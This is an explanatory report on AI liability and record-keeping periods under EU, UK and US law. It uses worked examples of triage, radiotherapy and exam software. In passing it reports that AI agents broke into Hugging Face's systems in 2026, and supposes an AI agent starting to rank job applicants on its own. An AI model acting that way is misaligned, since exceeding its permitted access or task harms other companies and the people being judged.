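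| New York RAISE Act | Report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year from 2028 |

### A complaint after the logs have gone

Suppose a woman applies for a job on 3 June 2030. The recruitment tool ranks her near the bottom and the employer rejects her. A year later, one of the employer's former staff tells her that the tool seemed to mark down people who had taken time off to raise children, and she complains to the authorities.

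The provider must still have the technical documentation, because the ten years run until 1 March 2039. The authorities can use it to find out how the provider trained and tested the tool and what accuracy it promised. But if six months was a suitable period, the employer could lawfully have deleted the log of her application in December 2030. There may then be no way to find out which version of the tool ranked her, what score it gave her, or whether a recruiter looked at her application before rejecting it.

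The employer could rerun her CV through the tool, but only if it still has the CV and the same version of the tool, which the provider may have updated or withdrawn by then. Even an exact repeat would cover only one applicant. Showing that the tool treats parents unfairly requires comparing many applicants, and most of their logs may be gone too.

Short retention also limits what monitoring can find. A hospital that sends 100 patients a day through its triage tool produces about 18,000 records in six months. If it checked them all and found no faults, it could use the rule of three to rule out fault rates above about 1 in 6,000, but not a rate of 1 in 10,000. The hospital can save the results of its checks and keep adding to them after deleting the logs, but it cannot use the deleted logs to investigate a new question, such as whether the tool had been misjudging patients with diabetes.

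There are good reasons to delete logs. They can contain sensitive information about people who will never complain, and deleting them limits how much a thief can steal. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a year holds about 10,000 records at any time if it deletes them after six months, but 60,000 if it keeps them for three years.

A company could reduce that risk by deleting the CVs early and keeping only the date, the tool's version and each applicant's score. These would show what happened to the woman and when, but perhaps not why. The company could also keep a random sample of complete records, which would help reveal a pattern across many applicants but probably wouldn't include her record. Preserving the logs as soon as someone complains takes little effort, but it comes too late for anyone who complains after a year.

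Authorities face the same problem. The AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. It can order a company to retain data needed for an investigation, and it can impose fines for up to five years after a breach ends. But such an order cannot restore logs the company has already deleted, so in the fourth year the AI Office could still be able to fine the company but lack the records to prove the breach.

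Victims of physical harm can wait even longer. The woman whom the triage tool misjudged in May 2034 learned the cause only in January 2038, and she can sue until 1 March 2039. The provider must keep its documents until the same day. Her medical record probably still contains the nurse's notes and her blood pressure, but the hospital could have deleted the tool's log of her visit in November 2034, more than three years before she knew she needed it.

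## How long after release can a developer be held liable?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives a victim three years to sue after learning the facts, but no longer than ten years from release, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear. The victim does not have to prove that the company was careless, but a victim who can prove it may have longer to sue under national law.

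The 1985 law that still covers older products has the same ten-year limit but no extension for injuries that are slow to appear. The new directive originally applied to products released "after 9 December 2026" and the 1985 law to products released before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union closed this gap in May 2026 by changing the new directive's date to 8 December.

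### Which software and which harms

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, including when it is supplied by subscription. People can therefore bring claims over a hosted AI model, even though such models generally fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and the model's provider counts as the manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover an e-book that states a dangerous drug dose, but it does cover a program that miscalculates the dose. A chatbot that states a wrong dose is harder to classify, and courts will have to decide whether it is more like the e-book or the program.

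Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. Someone who uses a laptop for both home and work could claim for the laptop, but not for files used even partly for work. Successful claimants recover the resulting costs, such as medical bills and lost income, and compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it.

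Lost money, a breach of privacy or discrimination does not by itself create a claim under the directive. A job applicant whom a recruitment tool marks down for having taken parental leave would have to rely on other laws, such as those on equal treatment, which have their own time limits. The owner of an AI agent that makes a bad payment would also have to rely on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. It also reports that the directive makes a company selling an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

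### One release date and five patients

Suppose a company releases radiotherapy software in the EU on 15 January 2027. The software uses AI to plan how much radiation each part of a patient's body should receive, and a defect sometimes causes healthy tissue to receive too much. A large overdose causes burns within weeks, while a smaller one can cause a second cancer decades later. The cut-off for claims is ordinarily 15 January 2037, but it is 15 January 2052 for injuries that are slow to appear.

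| Patient | Treatment | Injury appears | Patient learns the cause and the maker | Deadline to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | May 2030 | June 2030 | 1 March 2031 | 1 March 2034 |
| B | April 2035 | May 2035 | 1 June 2036 | 15 January 2037 |
| C | May 2030 | 2046 | 1 February 2047 | 1 February 2050 |
| D | May 2030 | 2053 | 2053 | None: the claim ended in January 2052 |
| E | February 2037 | March 2037 | April 2037 | None: the claim ended in January 2037 |

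Patient A gets the full three years, but Patient B gets seven and a half months because the ten years end first. Patient E's right to compensation ended about a month before the treatment that caused the burns. Any cut-off that runs from release can pass before an injury happens, and this is more likely the longer people use a product.

The three years can start before the patient knows all the relevant facts, if the patient should reasonably have known them. National law may pause the period, for example during settlement talks. A claim filed before a cut-off does not expire, however long the court takes to decide it.

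The 25-year limit applies only to people whose injury was hidden. Suppose the hospital had blamed a technician for Patient B's burns and discovered the software defect only in 2038. Patient B would have known about the burns for three years, but not their real cause. The directive grants the extension for the "latency of a personal injury", and its introductory notes refer to symptoms that are slow to emerge. On that wording, Patient B's claim would have ended in January 2037.

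This limit on the exception matters a great deal for AI. Asbestos and some drugs cause diseases that stay hidden for years. An AI system more often causes harm through a bad decision with a visible result, such as a missed tumour or a long wait in an emergency department, but the software's part in it stays hidden.

It is also unclear when the ten years begin for software sold over many years. Courts might follow the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act and count every copy as released on the day the company first offered the program. Patients at a hospital that bought the radiotherapy software in December 2036 would then be protected for about a month. But the directive starts the period when the "defective product which caused the damage" went on the market, and that product could be the hospital's own copy.

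### Defects that arise after release

A manufacturer that still controls a product cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after release if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification. Control includes being able to supply updates through another company and allowing somebody else to make changes.

The test is whether the manufacturer can supply updates, not whether it promised any. In the earlier example, the provider of the triage tool promised fixes until 1 March 2037, but people could claim until 1 March 2039. Suppose an attacker uses a newly discovered flaw in April 2038 to scramble the rankings, and a patient dies waiting. If the provider could still have sent the hospital a fix, it cannot defend itself by saying that the flaw became dangerous only after release. The attacker's part in the death does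 not reduce the provider's liability to the patient's family either.

The directive makes the manufacturer liable for harm that a missing update causes, but leaves the duty to provide updates to other laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act. *Recital 31*, Prighter's copy of that act's notes on liability, confirms that a lack of security updates could make the manufacturer liable. A company can therefore comply fully with a five-year support period and still owe compensation in year eight.

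The family would still have to show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court would consider the tool's expected lifespan, so the announced end of support might count in the provider's favour. But a warning does not make an unsafe product safe, and a contract with the hospital cannot take away a patient's rights. If the provider had issued the fix but the hospital had not installed it, the provider would have a much better defence, because it did not control installation.

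Liability for drift is harder to settle because the software has not changed and nobody has attacked it. The directive's introductory notes discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but its binding text covers any update "necessary to maintain safety". On the broader reading, a provider that could have retrained the tool is liable for failing to do so. A provider with no means of updating the tool could argue that the problem arose after release.

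If a product stays under the manufacturer's control after release, courts deciding how safe it should have been also consider the date that control ended, as well as the release date. If a provider releases a model in 2027 and controls it until 2034, a court can ask what safety people were entitled to expect in 2034. The existence of a better model or update does not by itself prove that the older version was defective. If it did, companies would have a reason to withhold improvements.

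A similar change affects the defence that nobody could have known about a defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew, and the relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer controlled the product. If a researcher publishes a new attack on AI models in 2031, a company that still controls its 2027 model can't defend itself by showing that the attack was unknown in 2027.

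These rules give companies some reason to give up control of a product, for example by shutting down the system that delivers updates, because they would not be liable for defects that arise afterwards. They would still be liable for defects that already existed, and customers might not want a product that nobody can repair.

### Different rules in different countries

Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven more had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

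The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and people suing a private company ordinarily cannot rely on it until their country has written it into national law. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot turn a clear ten-year limit into a 25-year one. If a country still hasn't adopted the directive into its law when the radiotherapy software goes on sale in January 2027, patients there may get the longer limit only if their parliament later passes a law that covers products already on the market.

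The periods of three, ten and 25 years should be the same everywhere once all the member states have put the directive into national law, since it forbids stricter or looser rules except where it says otherwise. One exception is the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A patient harmed by an undiscoverable defect could therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany.

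The ten-year limit also applies only to claims that need no proof of fault. National negligence laws still apply alongside the directive. In Germany, a fault-based claim for bodily injury can be brought up to 30 years after the act that caused the injury, so Patient E, who had no claim under the directive, could still sue there by proving that the company was careless. For an AI system, that might mean showing that the company ignored reports of overdoses or never checked how the software performed in hospitals.

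### American time limits

American law varies more, because each state sets its own cut-off for product claims or has none. Texas generally allows 15 years from the defendant's sale of the product. Tennessee allows ten years from the first purchase for use, or one year after the end of the product's anticipated life if that comes sooner. Washington State ends liability when a product's "useful safe life" is over. State law presumes this happens 12 years after delivery, but an injured person can present evidence that the product should have lasted longer. California and New York have no general cut-off for product claims, only limitation periods.

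Whether these limits cover an AI system depends on whether a court considers it a product, and American courts disagree. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) presents a paper by the law professor Mindy Duffourc, who reports that two states disagreed about whether the same online gambling app was a product. She adds that the traditional test for defects is hard to apply to AI products because they behave, while ordinary products have fixed properties. If a court treats a chatbot as a service, a cut-off written for product claims may not apply, but the victim will usually have to prove fault.

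The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by treating AI systems as products under federal law. It would let people sue developers on grounds including defective design and inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have since pressed for more, including criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that others can misuse.

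Congress set a national cut-off for claims against the makers of small aircraft and their parts in the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. Claims end 18 years after the aircraft is delivered to its first buyer, and a replacement part has its own 18-year period. The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying a scheduled passenger service at the time of the accident. The cut-off does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly hid required safety information from the aviation regulator, and it does not apply to claims involving people on the ground or patients on a medical flight.

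That last exception distinguishes people who chose to board an old aircraft from people who had no choice. Most patients in a triage queue resemble the second group, since they did not choose the software and cannot tell how old it is. The EU directive does not make this distinction.

The closest American equivalent to manufacturer's control is the duty to warn after sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, makes a seller liable if a reasonable seller would have given a warning after the sale and this one did not. Four conditions must hold:

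- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they do not know about the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning that they are able to act on.
- The risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

The duty has no end date of its own. A company that hosts a model has its customers' contact details and can reach them in minutes, so it would struggle to dispute that the second and third conditions are met. A developer that published its weights two years ago may not know who has them, but it could post a notice on the model's download page at almost no cost.

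The *Restatement* makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall or the seller began one and handled it carelessly. Some states do not impose even a duty to warn about dangers discovered only after the sale. Where a duty to warn has no end date, a legal time limit can still bar the claim. Courts applying the aircraft law have generally refused to let people avoid its 18-year limit by suing over a later failure to warn.

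### The British review

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the old European rule, which sets a ten-year limit with no exception for injuries that are slow to appear. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform for England and Wales, is now consulting on a change. Its provisional proposals, set out in *Product liability*, include a 25-year limit for latent harm and a definition of "product" that covers AI systems, even when customers download them. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow late that year, so any new law is some way off.

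| Rule | Final cut-off | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | 10 years, or 25 for slow-appearing injuries | Release |
| UK, current law | 10 years | Supply by the producer |
| UK, Law Commission proposal | 10 years, or 25 for latent harm | Supply by the producer |
| Texas | 15 years, with exceptions | Sale by the defendant |
| Tennessee | 10 years, or 1 year after the end of the anticipated life if sooner | First purchase for use |
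| Washington State | End of the useful safe life, presumed to be 12 years | Delivery |
| US small aircraft | 18 years | Delivery to the first buyer |
| California, New York | None | Not applicable |

### The case for a final cut-off

The usual justification for a time limit is that evidence disappears. Witnesses forget, companies reorganise, and after twenty years nobody may be able to tell whether a machine left the factory with a fault or developed one through poor maintenance. The directive's notes add that products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable for old products indefinitely.

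Both points are weaker for software. A stored copy of a 2027 model will be identical in 2047, and if somebody has also kept the patient's data and a computer that can run the model, an expert can repeat the calculation that caused the harm. It is harder to preserve a record of how the hospital's staff used the tool, which patients the hospital was receiving, and whether a doctor overrode the result. These circumstances can make a large difference, as the history of Epic's sepsis model showed.

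The AI Act also lets providers discard records before the longest liability periods end. In January 2037, ten years before Patient C learns what caused the cancer, the provider of the radiotherapy software may discard the documents it keeps under the Act. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, but this applies only to evidence the company still has. Patient C would instead have to ask the court to presume a defect because proving one had become excessively difficult, and would still need to show that a defect was likely. Losing the documents could also hurt the company if they would have shown that the hospital had used the wrong settings.

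The second justification is insurance. An insurer setting a price in 2027 has to estimate claims that might arrive decades later, under medical and legal standards that nobody can predict. If a company releases one new product a year, it has ten products open to claims at any time under a ten-year limit and 25 under a 25-year limit. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) says that insurers were among the groups that had asked for reform of the British rules, and that a suitable regime lets them price the risks of new technology adequately. This supports clear limits, but not necessarily short ones.

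The history of small aircraft suggests that liability with no time limit can drive a manufacturer out of a market. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed much of the fall on lawsuits over aircraft that were often decades old. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and resumed after the 1994 act set a cut-off for liability. Production recovered somewhat but never came close to its 1978 level. The economy was also growing in the late 1990s, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the cut-off.

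The third justification is closure. At some point a company should be able to close its accounts on an old product, and its buyers and investors should know what it owes. Closure also has some public value, because money reserved for very old claims can't be spent on improving current products. But a cut-off moves the cost of the harm to the injured person, or to whoever pays for that person's care.

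### The case against

A fixed cut-off can end a claim before the victim could have made it. The European Court of Human Rights considered such a case in *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* (2014). Hans Moor worked with asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s, was diagnosed in 2004 with a cancer that asbestos causes, and died the next year. Swiss courts rejected his family's claims because the law allowed ten years from the exposure, and that period had ended long before the cancer could have been diagnosed.

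The court ruled that Switzerland had violated the family's right of access to a court. It accepted that time limits serve legal certainty and protect defendants from stale claims. But it held that if scientific evidence shows a person could not have known about a disease, courts must take that into account when they calculate the time limit. Switzerland later raised its limit for personal injury to 20 years. In 2024 the court ruled against Switzerland again, in the case of a man who had lived near an asbestos factory as a child, and noted that scientists recognise no maximum delay between exposure and this cancer.

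The judgments support the directive's 25-year exception, but they also cast some doubt on whether 25 years is long enough, since asbestos diseases can take more than 40 years to appear. They are less helpful to most people harmed by AI. Moor had no symptoms to investigate, whereas a patient with heart damage knows about it and could in principle ask whether software contributed. It is unclear whether the court would extend its reasoning to someone who knew about the injury but had no realistic way of discovering its cause.

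The British ten-year cut-off is particularly hard on children. Many time limits do not start until a child turns 18, but this one applies regardless of age. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) points out that people injured as children can reach adulthood after their claim has ended. For example, if software released in January 2027 injures a three-year-old in 2030, the claim ends when the child is about ten, unless an adult has sued on the child's behalf.

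In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Lunt and Samuel (2026), solicitors at a firm that represents injured people, answer the objections to a longer British limit. They accept that lost documents, fading memories and higher premiums are legitimate concerns. They reply that digital tracking of products and legal duties to keep records have made old claims easier to judge, and that British courts already handle other cases where injuries are slow to appear. They also argue that manufacturers selling across Europe must prepare for a 25-year limit anyway, so the same limit in Britain would add little to their burden.

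The last argument works for a company that sells in both markets, but not for one that sells only in Britain, and even the first company would face additional claims. The point about records is stronger, if the records exist. For AI systems, the relevant records include logs, which a company may be allowed to delete after six months.

People who are too late can sue for negligence instead, but Lunt and Samuel note that they must prove fault and often a complicated chain of causes. This is already difficult with a hip implant. With an AI model, a patient might need to show what the developer should have noticed in the test results many years earlier.

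Nobody knows how many AI victims would lose their claims under a ten-year limit. The recall studies by Lee and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues found that most problems surfaced within a few years, but they had little or no data on devices more than a decade old. They also counted only problems that manufacturers acted on, and a claim that arrives after ten years is likely to concern a problem that nobody noticed.

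### The 2026 dispute over AI liability

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The withdrawal has divided the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI models to phone chargers, saying that everyone expects the manufacturer to pay when one explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

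The phone charger is a good comparison for physical injury, and the new product liability directive already does what van Sparrentak wants in those cases. The comparison does not fit the incident behind much of the debate. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses, however quickly it sued.

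The directive's periods start when a product is put on the market or into commercial use in the EU. A manufacturer that has done neither has a complete defence, so a model that causes harm during a test may fall outside the directive altogether. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, says several members of Parliament see a gap in the protection of people and businesses from such tests (interviewed in Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is sufficient.

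Kokalari and Virkkunen are right that the AI Act addresses part of this problem, since the Commission can investigate and fine developers, but a fine does not compensate the company or person harmed. Simply reviving the 2022 proposal would not settle how long developers stay liable, because it left the time limits for fault-based claims to each country. It would have made those claims easier to prove by helping victims obtain evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases.

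The British government faces a similar choice about cyberattacks. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches caused by insecure technology. The work will build on the Law Commission's review. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, nearly all of it in business losses of a kind that product liability law does not cover. If ministers make software companies liable for such losses, they will also have to decide how many years after release a company remains liable for a flaw.

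## When does an update or a new use restart the period?

A limit of ten years from release is easy to apply to a product that never changes, but software changes often. EU law restarts some periods after a substantial modification, a term that the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive each define. The definitions overlap but the consequences differ, so an update can start a new period under one law and not under another.

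### The legal tests

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules lets companies skip tests of anything the change did not affect.

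The Cyber Resilience Act's test is similar but concerns only cybersecurity and the product's purpose. Whether a change is substantial depends on its effect rather than its size. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the European Commission gave the example of adding a "remember me" option that keeps users logged in. The feature is small, but it stores login tokens that a thief could steal, so adding it is a substantial modification if the maker had not considered that risk. A patch that only repairs a flaw is usually not substantial, however much code it changes. But if an encryption program stops encrypting files on the user's computer and sends them to the maker's servers instead, the change is substantial even if the maker made it for security reasons.

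The European Union's liability directive adopts the test in the relevant product-safety rules, which for a high-risk AI system is presumably the AI Act's. Where those rules have no test, the directive requires that the change alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and that it also raise the risk, create a new hazard or change the nature of an existing one. A change that only makes a product safer would fail the directive's own test, but it might pass the AI Act's, which covers changes that affect compliance and does not specify that they must make it worse.

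### A new end date for security fixes

Accounts of the final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act seem to disagree about how a substantial modification affects the support period. Orrick and Addleshaw Goddard report that the maker must reassess the period after such a modification, but that the period does not automatically reset or lengthen. SCHUTZWERK and the consultancy Star report that each substantially modified version needs its own support period.

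Both accounts can be right. The maker must declare an end date for each modified version, working it out afresh from the usual criteria, chiefly how long people can expect to use that version. The new date may be the same as the one already announced. Suppose a maker has promised fixes until March 2036 and substantially modifies its program in March 2030. If customers will probably replace the program by 2036, the new version can keep the old date, because six years is more than the five-year minimum. If the maker modifies the program in March 2033 instead, the old date leaves only three years, which is enough only if the maker can show that people will have stopped using the new version by March 2036.

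### General-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the Commission applies a computing-power threshold only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission changed its position on original developers between the draft and final guidelines. Under the draft, a developer could have created a new model by modifying its own. The final version counts all the developer's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, so retraining does not restart the Code of Practice's ten-year period for keeping documentation.

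Another company becomes a provider if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train it, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below this threshold. A company that exceeds it only has to document its changes and the new data it used.

Companies can calculate this threshold in advance, but it measures the size of a change, while the Cyber Resilience Act's test depends on the change's effect. A company that used a hundredth of the original computing power to turn a general model into one that gives medical advice would not become the model's provider. It might still become the provider of a high-risk AI system built on that model, because the AI Act regulates models and systems separately.

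The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a court in a liability case could treat a developer's major update as a substantial modification even though the Commission regards it as part of the same lifecycle. Similarly, if the maker of a recruitment tool replaces its model with a newer version, the tool may need a new assessment even if the model does not count as new.

### Plans for future changes

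Regulators let companies have some changes assessed in advance, because companies would release fewer improvements if each one needed a new approval. In the United States, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make changes that follow the plan without applying again. For software that detects strokes, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the software still finds at least 90% of strokes. The plan would not let the manufacturer extend the software to tumours, because changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

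The AI Act does something similar in two ways. Its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, it also exempts changes in performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A planned change that makes the system break the Act's requirements is still unlawful, whether or not it restarts the period.

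The main difference is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can use it, but most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, so nobody outside the company has to approve their plans. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad plan avoids new assessments, and it may also keep the ten-year period from restarting, because the liability directive uses the AI Act's test. A provider that planned for "improvements to functionality" could leave victims of a much later version with less time to sue.

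Courts and authorities can prevent this by refusing to treat vague plans as foresight. The Commission's draft guidance on cybersecurity offers a reasonable standard. In one example, adding group chats to a messaging app is not a substantial modification, because the maker had described the feature, assessed its risks and designed safeguards before release.

### Two years of updates to exam software

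Suppose a company first supplies exam-monitoring software on 1 March 2028, and a university installs it that day on its servers and its students' laptops. The software watches students through their webcams and flags possible cheating, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The company promises security fixes until 1 March 2036.

The company releases a security patch each month. None of the patches changes the software's purpose or adds a risk, so no period restarts. If each patch restarted the liability period, the ten-year cut-off would move forward every month for as long as the company kept repairing its product.

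In 2029 the company retrains the software on recordings of past exams. The original assessment planned for this retraining and required that the software wrongly flag at most 1% of honest students overall and at most 1.5% in any group the company tests. The retrained version stays within both limits, so the period again does not restart. If it had wrongly flagged 4% of honest students with involuntary tics, the company could not have relied on that plan.

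On 1 March 2030 the company adds an essay-grading feature that it had not foreseen. Grading is a separate high-risk use, and CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The new purpose also meets the Cyber Resilience Act's test. The Commission's draft guidance has a comparable example, in which a dashboard that displays data from machines gains the ability to control them.

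| Event | AI Act: keep documents until | Cyber Resilience Act: supply fixes until | Liability directive: final cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2038 | 1 March 2036 | 1 March 2038, or 1 March 2053 for slow-appearing injuries |
| Monthly security patches | No change | No change | No change |
| Planned retraining, 2029 | No change | No change | No change |
| Grading added, 1 March 2030 | 1 March 2040 for the new version, after a new assessment | A date the company must reassess; 1 March 2036 is possible | 1 March 2040, or 1 March 2055 for slow-appearing injuries |

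If the company had promised fixes only until 1 March 2033, it would have to support the grading version until at least 1 March 2035, unless it could show that people would stop using that version sooner. The original liability dates still apply for a university that keeps the monitoring-only version. However, the company can stop repairing that version if the upgrade is free and brings no extra costs.

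The new liability period will help few students. They can claim under the directive for medically recognised psychological harm or the loss of private files, but not for a wrong grade or a false accusation of cheating alone. If the grading version deletes a student's family photographs in June 2039, the student can sue until 1 March 2040. Without the restart, the right to compensation would have ended in March 2038.

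The student could be worse off if another company had added the grading feature without the maker's involvement and then sold the modified software. That company would count as the manufacturer of the modified version, but it could escape liability by proving that the fault lay in a part it had not changed. The original maker could argue that its ten years had ended in 2038 because it had not made the modification. If a court accepted both arguments, the student would have nobody to sue under the directive.

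### Does a restart discourage improvement?

CERRE warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems, because they would fear a new round of obligations. It does not estimate how often this would happen, and companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper. But the concern is reasonable, especially for older products. Adding the grading feature after two years moves the company's final cut-off by two years, from 2038 to 2040, while adding it after nine years would move the cut-off by nine. A company might therefore avoid updating an old system when it most needs work.

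Ordinary security patches and properly planned retraining are among the most valuable improvements, and they do not restart the period. A maker that leaves a system alone can be liable for failing to provide safety updates if it still controls the software. A company that replaces an old product with an entirely new one also starts a new ten-year period. If modified products did not restart the period, the company could avoid this by calling the new product an update.

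The deterrent is probably greatest for products released before the rules began to apply, since one change can bring them under a law that did not cover them. In its March draft, the Commission required a maker that substantially modified such a product to comply with the whole Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick reports that the final guidance does not require the maker to bring the entire product into compliance, and Star reports that the duties cover only the affected parts unless the change undermines the security of the whole. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an older high-risk system loses its exemption entirely if its design changes significantly.

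artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* requires the Commission to publish guidelines on how to apply the AI Act's test. CERRE recommends that they include examples of changes that do and do not qualify, and numerical thresholds where feasible. That would help companies that currently cannot tell whether an improvement will restart anything, and may decide not to risk it.

### Many small changes

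A narrow definition, by contrast, can miss small changes that add up. Suppose each monthly update to the exam software also adjusts how it interprets eye movements, raising the share of honest students it wrongly flags by 0.05 percentage points. If the rate is 1% at release, it reaches 2.2% after 24 updates. In an exam taken by 2,000 honest students, the number wrongly flagged rises from 20 to 44, even though no single update looks substantial.

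Comparing each version with the previous one would almost certainly miss the change. The company would need results from about 500,000 honest students on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.05%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would need only about 1,350 on each to detect a rise from 1% to 2.2%. It should therefore compare every new version with the one it originally assessed.

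The legal tests support this approach because they refer to the original assessment. But the Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to keep their risk assessments up to date, and a company that compares each release only with its latest assessment will move its baseline every month. SCHUTZWERK advises makers to review the security-relevant changes in each release and to check whether the product's overall risk assessment is still accurate. The second check can help them notice gradual change if they keep the original assessment for comparison.

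CERRE suggests that the AI Office could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it says the benefit should be weighed against the extra work. Such a check would catch the worsening exam software, but it would not settle when the new period begins. If a check in March 2031 finds that three years of updates add up to a substantial modification, the ten years could run from the update that crossed the threshold, but that update may be impossible to identify. Counting from the latest version would be simpler, but people harmed by earlier versions would not benefit from the restart.

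### The same software in a different use

Customers can also change the risk without changing the software. Suppose the university never installs the grading version, but in 2030 its lecturers start using the monitoring software's suspicion scores to award participation marks. A student who often looks away from the screen would then get a lower grade.

The liability directive's ten-year period does not restart, because its definition requires a modification of the product, so the cut-off remains 1 March 2038. The company could still be liable before then for harm that the directive covers, since courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. The date for security fixes also stays the same, because the company has released nothing new.

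The result under the AI Act is less certain. Its definition requires "a change to an AI system", so the university could argue that it changed only its own marking practice. An authority could reply that the provider assessed the software for detecting cheating, and that using it for marks changes its intended purpose. The Act is clearer about systems that were not originally high-risk. A company that gives such a system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no code.

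Even that rule is difficult to apply to general-purpose assistants. CERRE describes an employer that gives all its staff an AI assistant. Some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates systematically. Many ordinary employers will become AI providers if summarising a CV is enough to trigger the rule. But if even systematic comparison is not enough, employers can rely on a chatbot to judge applicants although nobody has assessed it for that purpose. The practice may also spread gradually among staff, so a new period would have no obvious start date. An AI agent asked to fill a vacancy might start ranking applicants without anyone deciding that it should.

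Sometimes the purpose stays the same but the software affects more people. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer has a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs and starts using it for every job it advertises. The tool may never have ranked applicants for an accountant's job, but recruitment was already its intended purpose, so it is unclear whether the wider use counts as a substantial change.

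An update to one product can also change how another performs. CERRE imagines a hospital where one company's software scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's alarm uses those scores to set how closely it monitors them afterwards. The first company recalibrates its scores under a change plan, so its update is probably not substantial. The alarm's code has not changed, but it now receives scores that its maker did not test it on, and it may miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

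The original provider may not learn that a customer has modified its system or put it to a new use. According to CERRE, the AI Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a provider with thousands of customers may be unable to follow what each one does. If a provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) does not require it to cooperate with a customer that does so anyway. But CERRE notes that the provider might still owe help under Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of components and has no such exception.

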